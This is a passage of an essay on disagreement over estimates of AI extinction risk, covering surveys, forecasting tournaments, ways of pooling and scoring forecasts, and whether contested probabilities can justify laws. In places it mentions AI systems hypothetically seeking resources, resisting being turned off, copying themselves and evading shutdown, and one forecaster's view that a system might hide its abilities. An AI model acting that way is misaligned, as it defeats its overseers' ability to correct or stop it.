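Arguments do change some audiences' views. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a public talk at Harvard in March 2026. Soares, one of Carlsmith's most pessimistic reviewers, argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens extinction. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions.

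Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power if companies went largely unhindered. The median rose from the 40–60% band to 60–80%, and the average rose from about 51% to 57%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 did not change them.

| Previous familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change in percentage points |
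|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

This audience had chosen to attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its estimates were already far above those of AI researchers, whose median answer to a similar question in 2023 was 5%. Soares was the only advocate on stage, and he and the moderator wrote the study. The anonymous poll may have reduced any pressure to please the speaker but couldn't remove it. The size of the shift is therefore weak evidence of how other audiences would respond.

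Before the event, estimates were similar across levels of familiarity with the subject, but afterwards people who knew less about it tended to give higher ones. Newcomers also gained the most confidence, although they had heard the case only once. Only ten people described themselves as experts, too few to support a conclusion about experts. Still, it makes sense that an argument has the most effect the first time someone hears it, and the forecasters in the 2023 project had heard most of the arguments before, or heard them early on.

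### Why the estimates barely moved

Lack of time is now the least convincing explanation for the 2023 result. In surveys at the end, each side could list the other's best arguments in much the same words as the people who held them. Sceptics understood, for example, why an AI system with almost any goal might seek resources and resist being turned off. More time might still help, because people can summarise an argument fairly without seeing why it persuades others, and the concerned group spent less than half as many hours as the sceptics. But the sceptics remained unconvinced after 80 hours, which counts against the view that reading the arguments would be enough to convince them.

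Weak incentives are harder to rule out. The organisers paid participants in the 2023 project by the hour, and nobody will lose money or reputation over a forecast for 2100 any time soon. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for confirmation of what they already believe when they face less risk of an embarrassing mistake. They note that in the tournament the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. This fits their explanation, but it also fits a sincere belief that the danger is decades away. They also found that the same people overestimated how much AI risk other participants would forecast. This is better evidence for their explanation because the organisers could check those estimates.

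Selection must also have played a part in 2023, because the organisers chose people for strong disagreement, and people recruited as representatives of a side may feel obliged to defend it. But the tournament included many people with moderate views, and its groups hardly converged either. Other adversarial collaborations have done somewhat better. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said that no one's had, and 41% said that it was complicated. Those scholars could often run an experiment together to test their disagreement, which isn't possible for forecasts of the end of the world.

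The simplest explanation for the result is that the participants started from different priors. They mostly exchanged arguments they already knew and learned few new facts, so a Bayesian on either side would have had little reason to update. Theorems on agreement don't apply to people who start from different priors. But citing different priors mostly restates the disagreement unless we can say where the priors come from, and the participants' comments give some idea.

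The two groups disagreed partly about the burden of proof. Both accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they differed on which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that a species which has survived for hundreds of thousands of years would die out within decades. The concerned group thought it was the claim that humans would survive alongside something much more intelligent, given that many large mammals died out when humans arrived. Each side also thought that the other's scenario required a long chain of events, which is the same dispute over framing that Lifland and Soares raised about Carlsmith's premises.

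The groups also differed over how societies respond to danger. Sceptics expected people to notice early harm and restrict or shut down the systems responsible. Concerned participants pointed to companies and states with strong reasons to press on. Shared evidence had a visible effect here. Some of the concerned group lowered their estimates because the public reaction in the spring of 2023 was better than they had expected. It gave the sceptics little reason to change theirs, since they had already expected a reaction of that kind.

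### Whether the disagreement is deep

The philosopher Robert Fogelin argued in his 1985 essay "The Logic of Deep Disagreements" that people can settle a dispute by argument only if they share enough background beliefs and ways of resolving questions. Many heated disputes meet this condition, but in a deep disagreement the two sides clash over the framework that determines what counts as a reason, which Fogelin thought argument could not resolve. Abortion was one of his examples, since people can agree about all the biology and still disagree about the moral status of a fetus.

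Much of the 2023 evidence fits this description. The groups still disagreed after they understood each other's views, and they also disagreed about standards of evidence that aren't specific to AI. Sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, because the world tends to be more complicated than theories. Concerned participants distrusted base rates, because they thought no past case was similar enough. More arguments of a kind that people distrust won't persuade them, and Rosenberg and colleagues observe that the groups often talked past each other.

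But the disagreement seems less deep than the kind Fogelin described, because there is some evidence that both sides would accept. If METR reported that AI models could copy themselves, gather resources and evade shutdown, one sceptic would raise their estimate from 0.02% to 5%, and another from 0.5% to 5%. Most concerned participants would be less worried if years of testing found no such abilities. There were exceptions, including a concerned participant who would drop from 60% to 3% if the abilities were found, reasoning that only a well-behaved system would reveal what it could do. Still, each side could name observations that would count against its own view, which people in a deep disagreement usually can't do.

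The small effect of the best cruxes also doesn't prove that the disagreement is deep. Most of these cruxes concerned events before 2030, and a few years of news can settle only some questions about the rest of the century, even for people who interpret it in the same way. People within each camp also disagreed about which events would be bad signs, so the study captured something closer to 22 overlapping worldviews than to two complete ones.

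Fogelin's idea therefore fits how these forecasters treat arguments better than how they would treat observations. The concerned group accepts a theory of why AI systems would seek power as a reason, but most sceptics discount it. Both groups would accept a documented case of a system seeking power as a reason, though they might still disagree about how much it should change the probability estimate.

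## Averages and track records as reasons for trust

The two sides of the forecasting tournament barely changed their estimates over four months of argument. But people also accept estimates for indirect reasons, most often because many people gave similar ones or because the forecaster has been right before.

### When averaging removes error

Suppose 100 virologists each estimate how many laboratory infections a country will report next year, and the true number turns out to be 50. Their estimates are typically off by about 20, some too high and some too low. If their errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the average estimate is typically off by only about 2.

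Now suppose they all also relied on the same official report, which misses 15 infections a year. Averaging can't remove a mistake that everyone makes in the same direction:

expected squared error of the average = (shared error)² + (individual error)² / number of people

With 100 virologists this is 225 + 4, so the average typically misses by about 15. With 10,000 virologists the second term almost vanishes, but the typical miss is still about 15. A large survey therefore measures a group's average belief precisely, but that belief may be far from the truth.

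Even when members of a group share an error, the squared error of their mean estimate is never larger than the average squared error of their individual estimates. Anyone choosing between the mean and a random member's estimate should therefore choose the mean. This is only a weak reason to trust the mean if the whole group is badly wrong. We could discover a shared mistake about laboratory infections from next year's figures, but we will have no comparable check on estimates of human extinction.

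### Three ways to pool the same opinions

Even people who agree to use an average have to decide which one. Suppose three people put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1% and 50%. The ordinary mean is 17%. The geometric mean of the odds, which is the cube root of their product, corresponds to a probability of 2.1%. The median, or middle answer, is 1%.

| | Mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
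|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1% and 50% | 17% | 2.1% | 1% |
| The highest answer rises to 90% | 30% | 4.3% | 1% |
| The lowest answer falls to 0.0001% | 17% | 0.2% | 1% |

The mean depends almost entirely on the most worried person's answer. The geometric mean also responds strongly to the least worried person's answer, and a single answer of exactly 0% would make it zero. The median ignores how extreme the outer answers are, which protects it from people who exaggerate to move the result.

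Each rule has a good argument behind it. If one of the three people is right and we have no idea which, the chance of catastrophe is the mean. Also, if each person splits their estimate between accidents and deliberate attacks, the means for the two parts sum to the mean for the whole, which the other two rules don't guarantee.

The geometric mean makes more sense if each person's odds are a noisy reading of the same evidence. It also gives the same result whether people update on new evidence before or after pooling. If the three people see a report and agree that it has a likelihood ratio of 10, the geometric mean gives 18% in either order. The arithmetic mean gives 34% if they update first and 67% if they pool first.

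So the choice of rule can change the answer by a factor of 17 even when everyone's estimate stays the same, and no rule has all of these advantages. This is also why Alex Bates and his critics could get such different totals from one survey. Forecasts of dates involve further choices. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that an analyst has to use judgement to fit a continuous curve to each person's few answers, and again to then combine the curves.

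### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

The average people cite most often in debates about AI comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), a survey of researchers. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues tried to contact everyone who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. They offered $50 for about 15 minutes' work and received 2,778 responses. To keep the survey short, they randomly gave each person one of three questions about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

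| Cause of the outcome | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The mean is about three times the median in the first row because a minority gave very high answers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of those 1,321 answers ran from 0% to 70%. Some people answered 0% and others 100%, so the geometric mean of the odds is undefined. An analyst would first have to replace those answers with less extreme ones, and the choice of replacements would affect the result.

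In the last row, the researchers who considered only loss of control gave higher answers than those who considered all the ways AI advances could cause extinction. This is strange, because loss of control is one of those ways and can't be more probable than all of them together. The 2022 survey had found the same pattern. Naming a cause probably makes the outcome easier to imagine. Averaging doesn't remove an effect like this, because the wording influences everyone who reads it.

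Other changes in wording may matter much more. Grace and colleagues mention an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that differed by nearly six orders of magnitude. The lower answers came from people who had seen examples of rare events, such as the one in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". Many people may write 5% when they only mean "unlikely".

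In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, lead researcher Katja Grace doubts that this explains the result. Someone who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to write a whole number would naturally write 0% or 1%. It's also hard to see what the many answers of 10% or 50% would then mean. Her reply is reasonable, but nobody has run the experiment on AI researchers, so we don't know how much their answers would change.

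### The researchers who didn't answer

Only 15% of the researchers who received the invitation took part. Grace points out that this is normal for a survey of this size, but a normal response rate can still produce a biased sample. Narayanan and Kapoor list non-response among the survey's serious limitations.

AI Impacts has several good answers to the objection that people worried about AI risk were more likely to take part. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, so most people couldn't have decided whether to take part based on their views about extinction. Of those who started the survey, 95% finished it, so few left when the subject came up. The people least likely to take part out of concern about AI risk, those who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of superhuman machines, also gave a median of 5%.

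These answers make it unlikely that a few activists produced the result, but they don't rule out a moderate bias, which would be enough to change the headline. At most 45% of respondents gave less than 5%. If a little over half of the non-respondents would have done so, the median for everyone invited would be below 5%. Whatever the response rate, the survey still shows that concern is common among people who work in AI, because more than a thousand published researchers gave at least 5%.

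Grace and colleagues compared public information about 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, and found that researchers in industry were only 61% as likely to respond as the average invitee. Women were 66% as likely, and people whose work had at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. Most of these characteristics had little to do with respondents' opinions about AI, but the non-respondents' opinions are unknown.

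Asking non-respondents again doesn't help much. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes another survey, whose organisers personally pressed 28 people who hadn't replied and got answers from three. One non-respondent had explained that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". The three new answers gave no sign that non-respondents expected human-level AI later than respondents did, but three are too few to show much.

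Even if the sample is perfect, researchers may also share a bias. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people enter the field because they believe AI can change the world, and that someone who believes this will also take AI's dangers seriously. Kestin and Soares note that career choice could have the opposite effect, since people who expect AI to cause a disaster might not want to build AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. In Grace's survey, people who had thought a lot about the question gave a median of 9%, but they may have thought about it because they were already worried.

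The average therefore depends heavily on whom the organisers ask. The Harvard audience, for example, gave much higher estimates. Someone who wants to defer to "most people who have considered this" has to choose a group first, which raises the reference class problem again.

### Agreement among language models

In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the first of the three survey questions. He asked each model five times and averaged its answers.

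| | AI researchers, 2023 | Language models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 10% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 10.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 0% to 70% | 3.5% to 15.8% |
| Standard deviation, in percentage points | 23.0 | 4.6 |

The standard error of the mean is 4.6 divided by the square root of 241, or 0.3 percentage points, which gives a range of about 9.6% to 10.8%. This range only shows how precisely Kauk measured the typical output of a language model. Treating these as 241 independent judgements would make them look like very strong evidence that the answer lies in that range.

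The models aren't independent, because their developers trained them on much of the same text, which probably included the researcher survey and many articles about it. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Developers also adjust their models after training, often by similar methods, to give moderate and acceptable answers. Anyone who counts the survey as evidence and then adds the models' answers is partly counting the survey twice.

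If the true chance of extinction through AI were 0.1%, people would still have written the same articles about it, so models trained on those articles would probably still give about 10%. Evidence that is equally probable whether the risk is 0.1% or 10% has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change anyone's credence between the two.

Kauk found two patterns that simply averaging human text doesn't explain. The typical estimate rose from 7% for the cheapest models to 13% for the most expensive, which are usually more capable. When models reasoned for longer, their best guesses hardly changed, but the upper ends of their ranges rose. Kauk considers whether more capable models have some knowledge of what they can do. He also gives a less interesting explanation for why newer models agree more closely, which is that they may share even more of their training data. He suggests that developers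 could distinguish the two explanations by leaving published risk estimates out of the training data and seeing whether the answers change.

### How to grade a forecast

A track record seems more promising than an average, because it compares opinions with what happened. To build one, we need a scoring rule. The squared distance between forecast and outcome, which Horowitz used as a penalty in the election example, is called the Brier score. The logarithmic score uses the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If we reverse its sign, a lower number is better under both rules. The table gives both scores for Ana's and Ben's forecasts.

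| | Ana (0.1%) | Ben (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier penalty if there is no catastrophe | 0.000001 | 0.01 |
| Brier penalty if there is one | 0.998 | 0.81 |
| Logarithmic penalty if there is no catastrophe | 0.001 | 0.105 |
| Logarithmic penalty if there is one | 6.9 | 2.3 |

Forecasters average these penalties over many questions. Both rules reward people for stating their real credence, but the logarithmic rule penalizes confident mistakes far more heavily. Anyone who gives 0% to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, which no later forecasts can offset.

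Narayanan and Kapoor worry that this harshness pushes uncertain forecasters towards the top of their range. Suppose someone thinks the chance of a disaster is either 0.01% or 1%, with equal probability. The logarithmic rule rewards an answer of about 0.5%, the mean. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the median of such a range may be closer to what we mean by a person's true belief. But this person's overall probability of disaster is about 0.5%, so the logarithmic rule doesn't inflate it, and the Brier score rewards the same answer.

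### A forecaster who never goes below 1%

More importantly, they claim that no track record can show whether someone exaggerates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer questions about events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million.

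F is the better forecaster, but G's mistakes affect only one question in a hundred, and each one worsens G's score only slightly. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that for F to have a 95% chance of the better score, each must make about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that this kind of exaggeration is "simply empirically undetectable".

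Their estimate is meant to give only the order of magnitude. With the constants included, the logarithmic figure is about 2 billion. So many questions are needed because F's advantage averages only 0.000025 per question, while luck typically moves the score on a single question by about 0.5.

But this calculation assumes that F and G answer different questions, so one may get luckier events. Forecasting tournaments usually give everyone the same questions. F and G then receive identical scores on the 99% of questions where they agree, so luck on those questions doesn't affect the difference between their total scores.

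| Questions | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| F and G answer different questions | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| F and G answer the same questions | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| The same questions, all about events with a chance below 1% | about 1,000 | about 800 |

Bigger exaggerations are easier to catch. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose true chance is one in a million. Almost certainly, none will happen. If the forecaster's estimates were right, the probability of that would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. So a few hundred well-chosen questions would be enough to cast serious doubt on the estimates.

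An organisation could therefore, in principle, detect exaggeration of small risks by asking for probability estimates for hundreds of unlikely events. This would still be hard for the smallest probabilities, because discrediting an estimate of 0.01% in the same way takes about 30,000 events. Events that share a cause, such as bank failures in one financial crisis, also provide much less information than independent ones.

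Even a forecaster who passed such a test would have shown skill only at predicting other kinds of rare events. For extinction forecasts, the lack of similar events to score them against is therefore a bigger obstacle than any weakness in the scoring rules.

### The tournament's short-range forecasts

The 2022 persuasion tournament provides a real track record. Its organisers hoped to learn whether people who are good at short-range forecasts tend to give higher or lower estimates of existential risk. By mid-2025 they knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions, on subjects such as AI, climate technology and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises the scores.

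The correlations between short-range accuracy and estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Neither Ana nor Ben can therefore cite these accuracy scores as a reason to trust their own estimate over the other's.

The result is weaker than it sounds, though. There were only 38 questions, many of them on related subjects, so luck greatly affects each person's score and hides any real correlation. The participants were also fairly similar in skill. The tournament's most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, whereas a comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

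The scores support averaging, at least for short-range questions. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual. But two simple rules also beat the individuals. One predicted no change, and the other predicted that the current trend would continue. The median may have done slightly better than the first rule, but there was no sign that it beat the second.

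It was also badly wrong about AI. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual results on three tests of AI models, and to an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
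| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Language models improved faster than people expected, and this one fact probably explains all four results. The evidence may therefore be worth little more than a single question, which would favour the domain experts as judges of AI progress by a ratio of between 2 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1, but that would be justified only if the tests were independent.

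The experts' advantage also disappeared on climate technology, where they expected much more progress than occurred. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. Experts on both AI and climate expected faster change than the superforecasters did. Since this made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate, it may reflect optimism about their own subjects more than insight.

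### Forecasts of AI progress up to 2026

Since then, AI has continued to surprise forecasters. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

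| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
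| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median AI researcher, December 2024) | September 2026 |

The last row shows that the average of many experts' estimates can still be far off. More than a thousand researchers took part in that survey, and their median was wrong by almost three decades. They had a lot of relevant knowledge, but they seem to have shared an expectation about how hard mathematics would be for AI, and a larger sample would not have corrected it.

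People haven't always underestimated AI progress, however. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared researchers' forecasts from 2016 with events up to the release of ChatGPT and judged them "just right" overall. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median forecasts for 2025 were about right on FrontierMath and on a test of AI research skills, but 20 percentage points too low on a test of hacking. Todd himself overestimated revenue from leading AI models, which he expected to reach $225 billion by the end of 2026. He and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have little visible effect on employment and economic growth by now.

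### From AI progress to extinction

Someone who predicted fast progress has earned some trust about what AI systems will be able to do next. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that skill at predicting AI milestones is measurable and is a reason to expect good milestone forecasts in future.

How much this matters for a person's estimate of extinction risk depends on why the estimate is low. In Carlsmith's argument, progress mainly affects the premise about capability. The superforecasters who answered his questions had given high probabilities to the premises about capability and incentives, so raising both to 100% only raises the product of their answers from 0.2% to 0.3%. Their estimate was low because they thought serious harm was unlikely and a permanent loss of human power was very unlikely, and being wrong about mathematics tests doesn't show that they were wrong about either of those.

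Underestimating the pace of AI progress matters for risk because early arrival leaves less time to prepare. A forecaster who repeatedly underestimates change in one area also has some reason to suspect they do so in others. But the forecasts that went wrong were mostly about what AI systems can do, while forecasts about their effects on jobs and growth went fairly well, and extinction would depend on both capabilities and effects. People can use this record to support different views, citing the employment figures to argue that society absorbs new technology slowly, or the test scores to argue that capabilities come first and effects follow.

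Forecasters could be tested on questions about the later premises, such as how often companies will find that their systems have resisted instructions, how quickly governments will respond to an incident, or how much damage an AI system will do before people shut it down. Success on these questions would be better evidence that they can forecast alignment and disempowerment than success on FrontierMath, although none of the questions involves the permanent loss of control that matters most.

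### Why bets on extinction can't pay

People who disagree about an election can bet on it, and the odds they accept show how confident they are. A bet on extinction doesn't work, because nobody would survive to collect. Ana could accept £10 from Ben in return for promising him £100 if humanity dies out by 2100, even if she thought extinction was very likely. A prediction market contract that paid only after extinction would be worthless for the same reason, so its low price would not indicate how likely extinction is.

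Ana could instead pay Ben now, and Ben could repay her later if humanity survives. If Ana gives Ben £100, and we ignore interest, Ben expects to break even with a repayment of £111, because he thinks there is a 90% chance that he will have to make it. Ana, with her credence of 0.1%, expects to break even at £100.10. Both expect to gain from any repayment between those two amounts.

Over several decades, though, this arrangement is much like an ordinary loan. Spread over the 74 years to 2100, Ben's 10% risk is worth only about 0.14 percentage points of interest a year. Ana's doubts about whether Ben or his heirs will repay her, and Ben's preference for having money now, would each affect the interest rate far more, so observers couldn't work out either person's credence from the terms. The arrangement works better for people who expect extinction within a few years, since the risk is then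 large compared with ordinary interest, but Ben can gain from it only if he spends the money before extinction.

### Rewarding people for predicting each other

Reciprocal scoring is meant to reward careful forecasts without waiting for the outcome. It rewards forecasters for predicting what others will say about the same question. The tournament's organisers used a version of it for questions about the distant future.

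Ben can't read other people's minds, so the idea is that he can best predict their answers by studying the evidence carefully and assuming that they will do the same. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the method has worked in some practical settings. When forecasters predicted the effects of Covid-19 policies, those with reciprocal rewards did as well as those with ordinary scoring.

They point out that the method depends on two assumptions. The first is that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth. This is plausible for a Covid policy, because careful people move towards the same answer when they study data on earlier policies. It is doubtful for extinction, because people who study the same material for months still disagree as much as before.

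The second assumption is that forecasters have no easier way to predict one another. They now have one, because the medians from the 2022 tournament are published. If Ben privately believes 10% but expects the others to stay near a published median, he does best by staying near it too. Estimates in a future tournament could then converge even if nobody had learned anything about the risk.

Answers under this method are also easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct a report from LEAP, its regular panel of AI experts, as a reader explains in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*. The report presented 23% as the probability of a scenario with rapid AI progress by 2030. But the experts had estimated what share of the panel would choose that scenario in 2030 as the closest match to events. An expert could be certain that 23% of the panel would choose it and still think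 those panelists would be wrong.

Reciprocal scoring also makes shared errors worse. A forecaster who notices a mistake that everyone else has made gains by repeating it, unless the others are about to notice it too. Ordinary scoring would reward the correction once the outcome was known.

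## Whether a contested probability can justify a law

Ben can act on his 10% estimate without persuading anybody. He can store food, move to an island or give half his salary to vaccine research, and if his estimate is far too high, most of the harm falls on him. Suppose he becomes a minister and proposes a ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous. Virologists who continue could go to prison, and patients might wait longer for new vaccines. They can fairly ask Ben to justify the ban. If he answers only that his credence is 10%, he has described his own belief and given a virologist who believes 0.1% no reason to accept the ban.

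If the ban would remove a fifth of the risk, it lowers the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points on Ben's estimate and 0.02 points on Ana's. Ben should be willing to impose costs about a hundred times as large as those Ana would accept. A cheap safety rule might make sense on both estimates, so their disagreement matters most for costly laws, which also most need a justification.

### Public justification

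Public justification is the defence of a law by reasons that the people bound by it could accept despite their differing outlooks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* states the underlying principle that a coercive law is justified only if every member of the public has sufficient reason to endorse it. A person has sufficient reason if something supports the law from her point of view and nothing defeats that support. Many theorists add a presumption in favour of liberty, so whoever wants to interfere with it must justify doing so.

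John Rawls made this idea central to political philosophy in the 1990s. He thought that free people would go on disagreeing about fundamental questions even if they were well informed, intelligent and well-meaning. He attributed this to the "burdens of judgement", which include complex evidence, vague concepts and the need to weigh competing considerations. Ana and Ben face all three, because their evidence is complex, "destroys civilisation" is vague, and they have to weigh a long record of survival against new technology.

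When two people disagree about the probability of a catastrophe, the burdens of judgement don't imply that both are right. If the uniqueness thesis is true, at least one has misjudged the evidence. But careful people make such mistakes, so neither can dismiss the other as unreasonable.

The principle would be useless if anyone could block a law out of stubbornness or ignorance. Theorists therefore ask what people would accept if they knew more and reasoned better. A person with complete information and perfect reasoning would be like the reasonable observer, whom nobody can consult. Such a person would also know whether the pandemic was coming and wouldn't need a probability. Gerald Gaus and Kevin Vallier instead imagine people with adequate information and ordinary powers of reasoning. The forecasters in the 2023 adversarial collaboration probably came close to that standard, and their groups'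 estimates still differed by a factor of more than a hundred.

Theorists also disagree about which political decisions need this kind of defence. Rawls required it for constitutional essentials and basic questions of justice, while Gaus and Jonathan Quong require it for individual laws. Rawls's version would probably not cover a rule about air filters in laboratories, but both versions would cover constant surveillance of everyone who could build a virus.

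### Three tests for a reason

Vallier distinguishes a person's reasons from the standards used to evaluate them, such as rules of evidence. This distinction gives three tests, from loosest to strictest.

| Test | Ben's reason passes if other people agree that |
|---|---|
| Intelligibility | Ben's own standards justify it for him |
| Accessibility | standards they share with Ben justify it for him |
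| Shareability | standards they all share justify it for everyone |

Gaus and Vallier think reasons need only be intelligible. Almost any estimate of catastrophic risk can meet this standard once the person who holds it explains it. Ana can see why someone who trusts theoretical arguments and distrusts base rates would arrive at 10%. But her own reasons for 0.1% are just as intelligible, and on this view each person must have sufficient reason of her own to accept a law, so Ana's reasons can make the ban unjustified.

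Critics object that hardly any law could be justified on these terms. Gaus replies that people usually prefer an imperfect rule to no rule. His reply helps with laboratory safety, since Ana would rather have Ben's strict regulations than none. It helps less with a ban on AI development, because many opponents would prefer no rule.

Gaus and Vallier's view makes other laws easier to justify. If Ana wants better air filters to protect laboratory staff and Ben wants them to prevent a pandemic, both have sufficient reason to support a rule requiring them, even if they disagree about how likely a pandemic is.

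Badano and Bonotti (2020), in *Rescuing Public Reason Liberalism's Accessibility Requirement*, object that a reason supported only by Ben's standards is really a private one. They defend accessibility instead, and for science they take the shared standards from Thomas Kuhn, who thought a theory should be accurate, consistent, broad in scope, simple and fruitful. Scientists who weigh these qualities differently can reach opposite conclusions. Each conclusion is accessible as long as the person who holds it makes no gross mistake, such as ignoring a counterexample. Citizens don't have to understand the science now, as long as they could have learned to follow it if they had chosen to.

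People must also agree that the standards apply to the subject. Badano and Bonotti give the example of followers of Kant, who may accept conceptual analysis in other fields but deny that it can show anything about God. Arguments for God's existence are therefore not accessible to them.

Estimates of the risk of laboratory accidents seem to pass this test. Lipsitch, Inglesby and Fouchier argued about the same infection records in terms that both sides understood, even though their results differed by a factor of tens of millions. Estimates of the risk of extinction through AI are harder to classify. Narayanan and Kapoor resemble the Kantians, since they accept probabilities in other fields but deny that anyone can estimate this one reliably. Badano and Bonotti would probably regard this as a dispute within science, because AI systems and governments are part of the natural and social world.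 They would compare it to the dispute between economists who use psychology and those who don't.

That seems right for many of the reasons behind the estimates, such as the results of tests for whether AI systems resist being switched off. It is less convincing for the estimates themselves. Kuhn's standard of accuracy requires a theory to agree with experiments and observations, and no observation so far clearly favours an estimate of 10% over one of 1%.

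Shareability excludes far more. In climate science, nearly everyone who understood the evidence might accept that human emissions are warming the planet, but experts still dispute the timing and how much particular countermeasures would achieve. An estimate of the rate of asteroid impacts might be shareable, but no estimate for engineered pandemics or AI is. Rawls seems to want a standard this strict when he admits the conclusions of science only "when these are not controversial". Badano and Bonotti think he was wrong, because controversy is normal in good science.

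The choice of test matters because an accessible reason can be enough to pass a law. On Badano and Bonotti's reading, Rawls expected citizens to offer such reasons for and against a law and then vote, since "unanimity of views is not to be expected". A majority could then use Ben's 10% estimate to justify banning the research, even though Ana reasonably rejects it. If reasons had to be shareable, the majority couldn't justify the ban with that estimate.

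### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

The best-known argument against using these estimates in government comes from Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. It can be set out in six steps:

1. A government should not restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject.
2. A forecaster can try to persuade a sceptic in only three ways: by induction from past cases, by deduction from a theory, or by subjective judgement.
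3. Induction fails for extinction through AI, because no past event is similar enough.
4. Deduction fails, because nobody has a reliable theory of how AI and its governance will develop.
5. Subjective judgement gives the sceptic no reason to agree, because estimates vary enormously and no track record shows whose judgement to trust.
6. Reasonable people can therefore reject any particular estimate, and governments should not restrict AI development because of one.

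People have suggested estimating the risk by induction from animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that we can't infer from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

They illustrate deduction with a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds, because he has worked out that the man is searching for a jewel hidden in one of six busts. He assumes everything else about the man's behaviour is predictable. Nobody understands AI companies and governments that well. Some researchers have tried to predict how much computing human-level AI would need by estimating how much the brain does, but even a correct answer wouldn't show whether people could control the result.

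On subjective judgement, the evidence about track records supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since nobody has scored forecasters on anything much like extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor call their argument empirical and accept that better evidence could change it. They are most worried about policies that impose heavy, uneven burdens, such as a ban on releasing AI models that anyone can download and modify. For less burdensome measures, such as preparing for economic disruption, they think it matters less whether every reasonable person would accept a forecast.

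### Defences of the numbers

The blogger Scott Alexander defends probabilities for one-off events in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He argues that "unlikely" could mean either a 5% or a 25% chance of a Mars landing by 2050, and a space agency might act differently depending on which it was. He also argues that if Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters, gives a 17% chance that a president will be impeached, an oil trader will do better in the long run by using such estimates than by guessing.

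Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander about one-off events and object only to using probability estimates of such events in policy. Unlike the oil trader, a minister has to explain decisions to other people.

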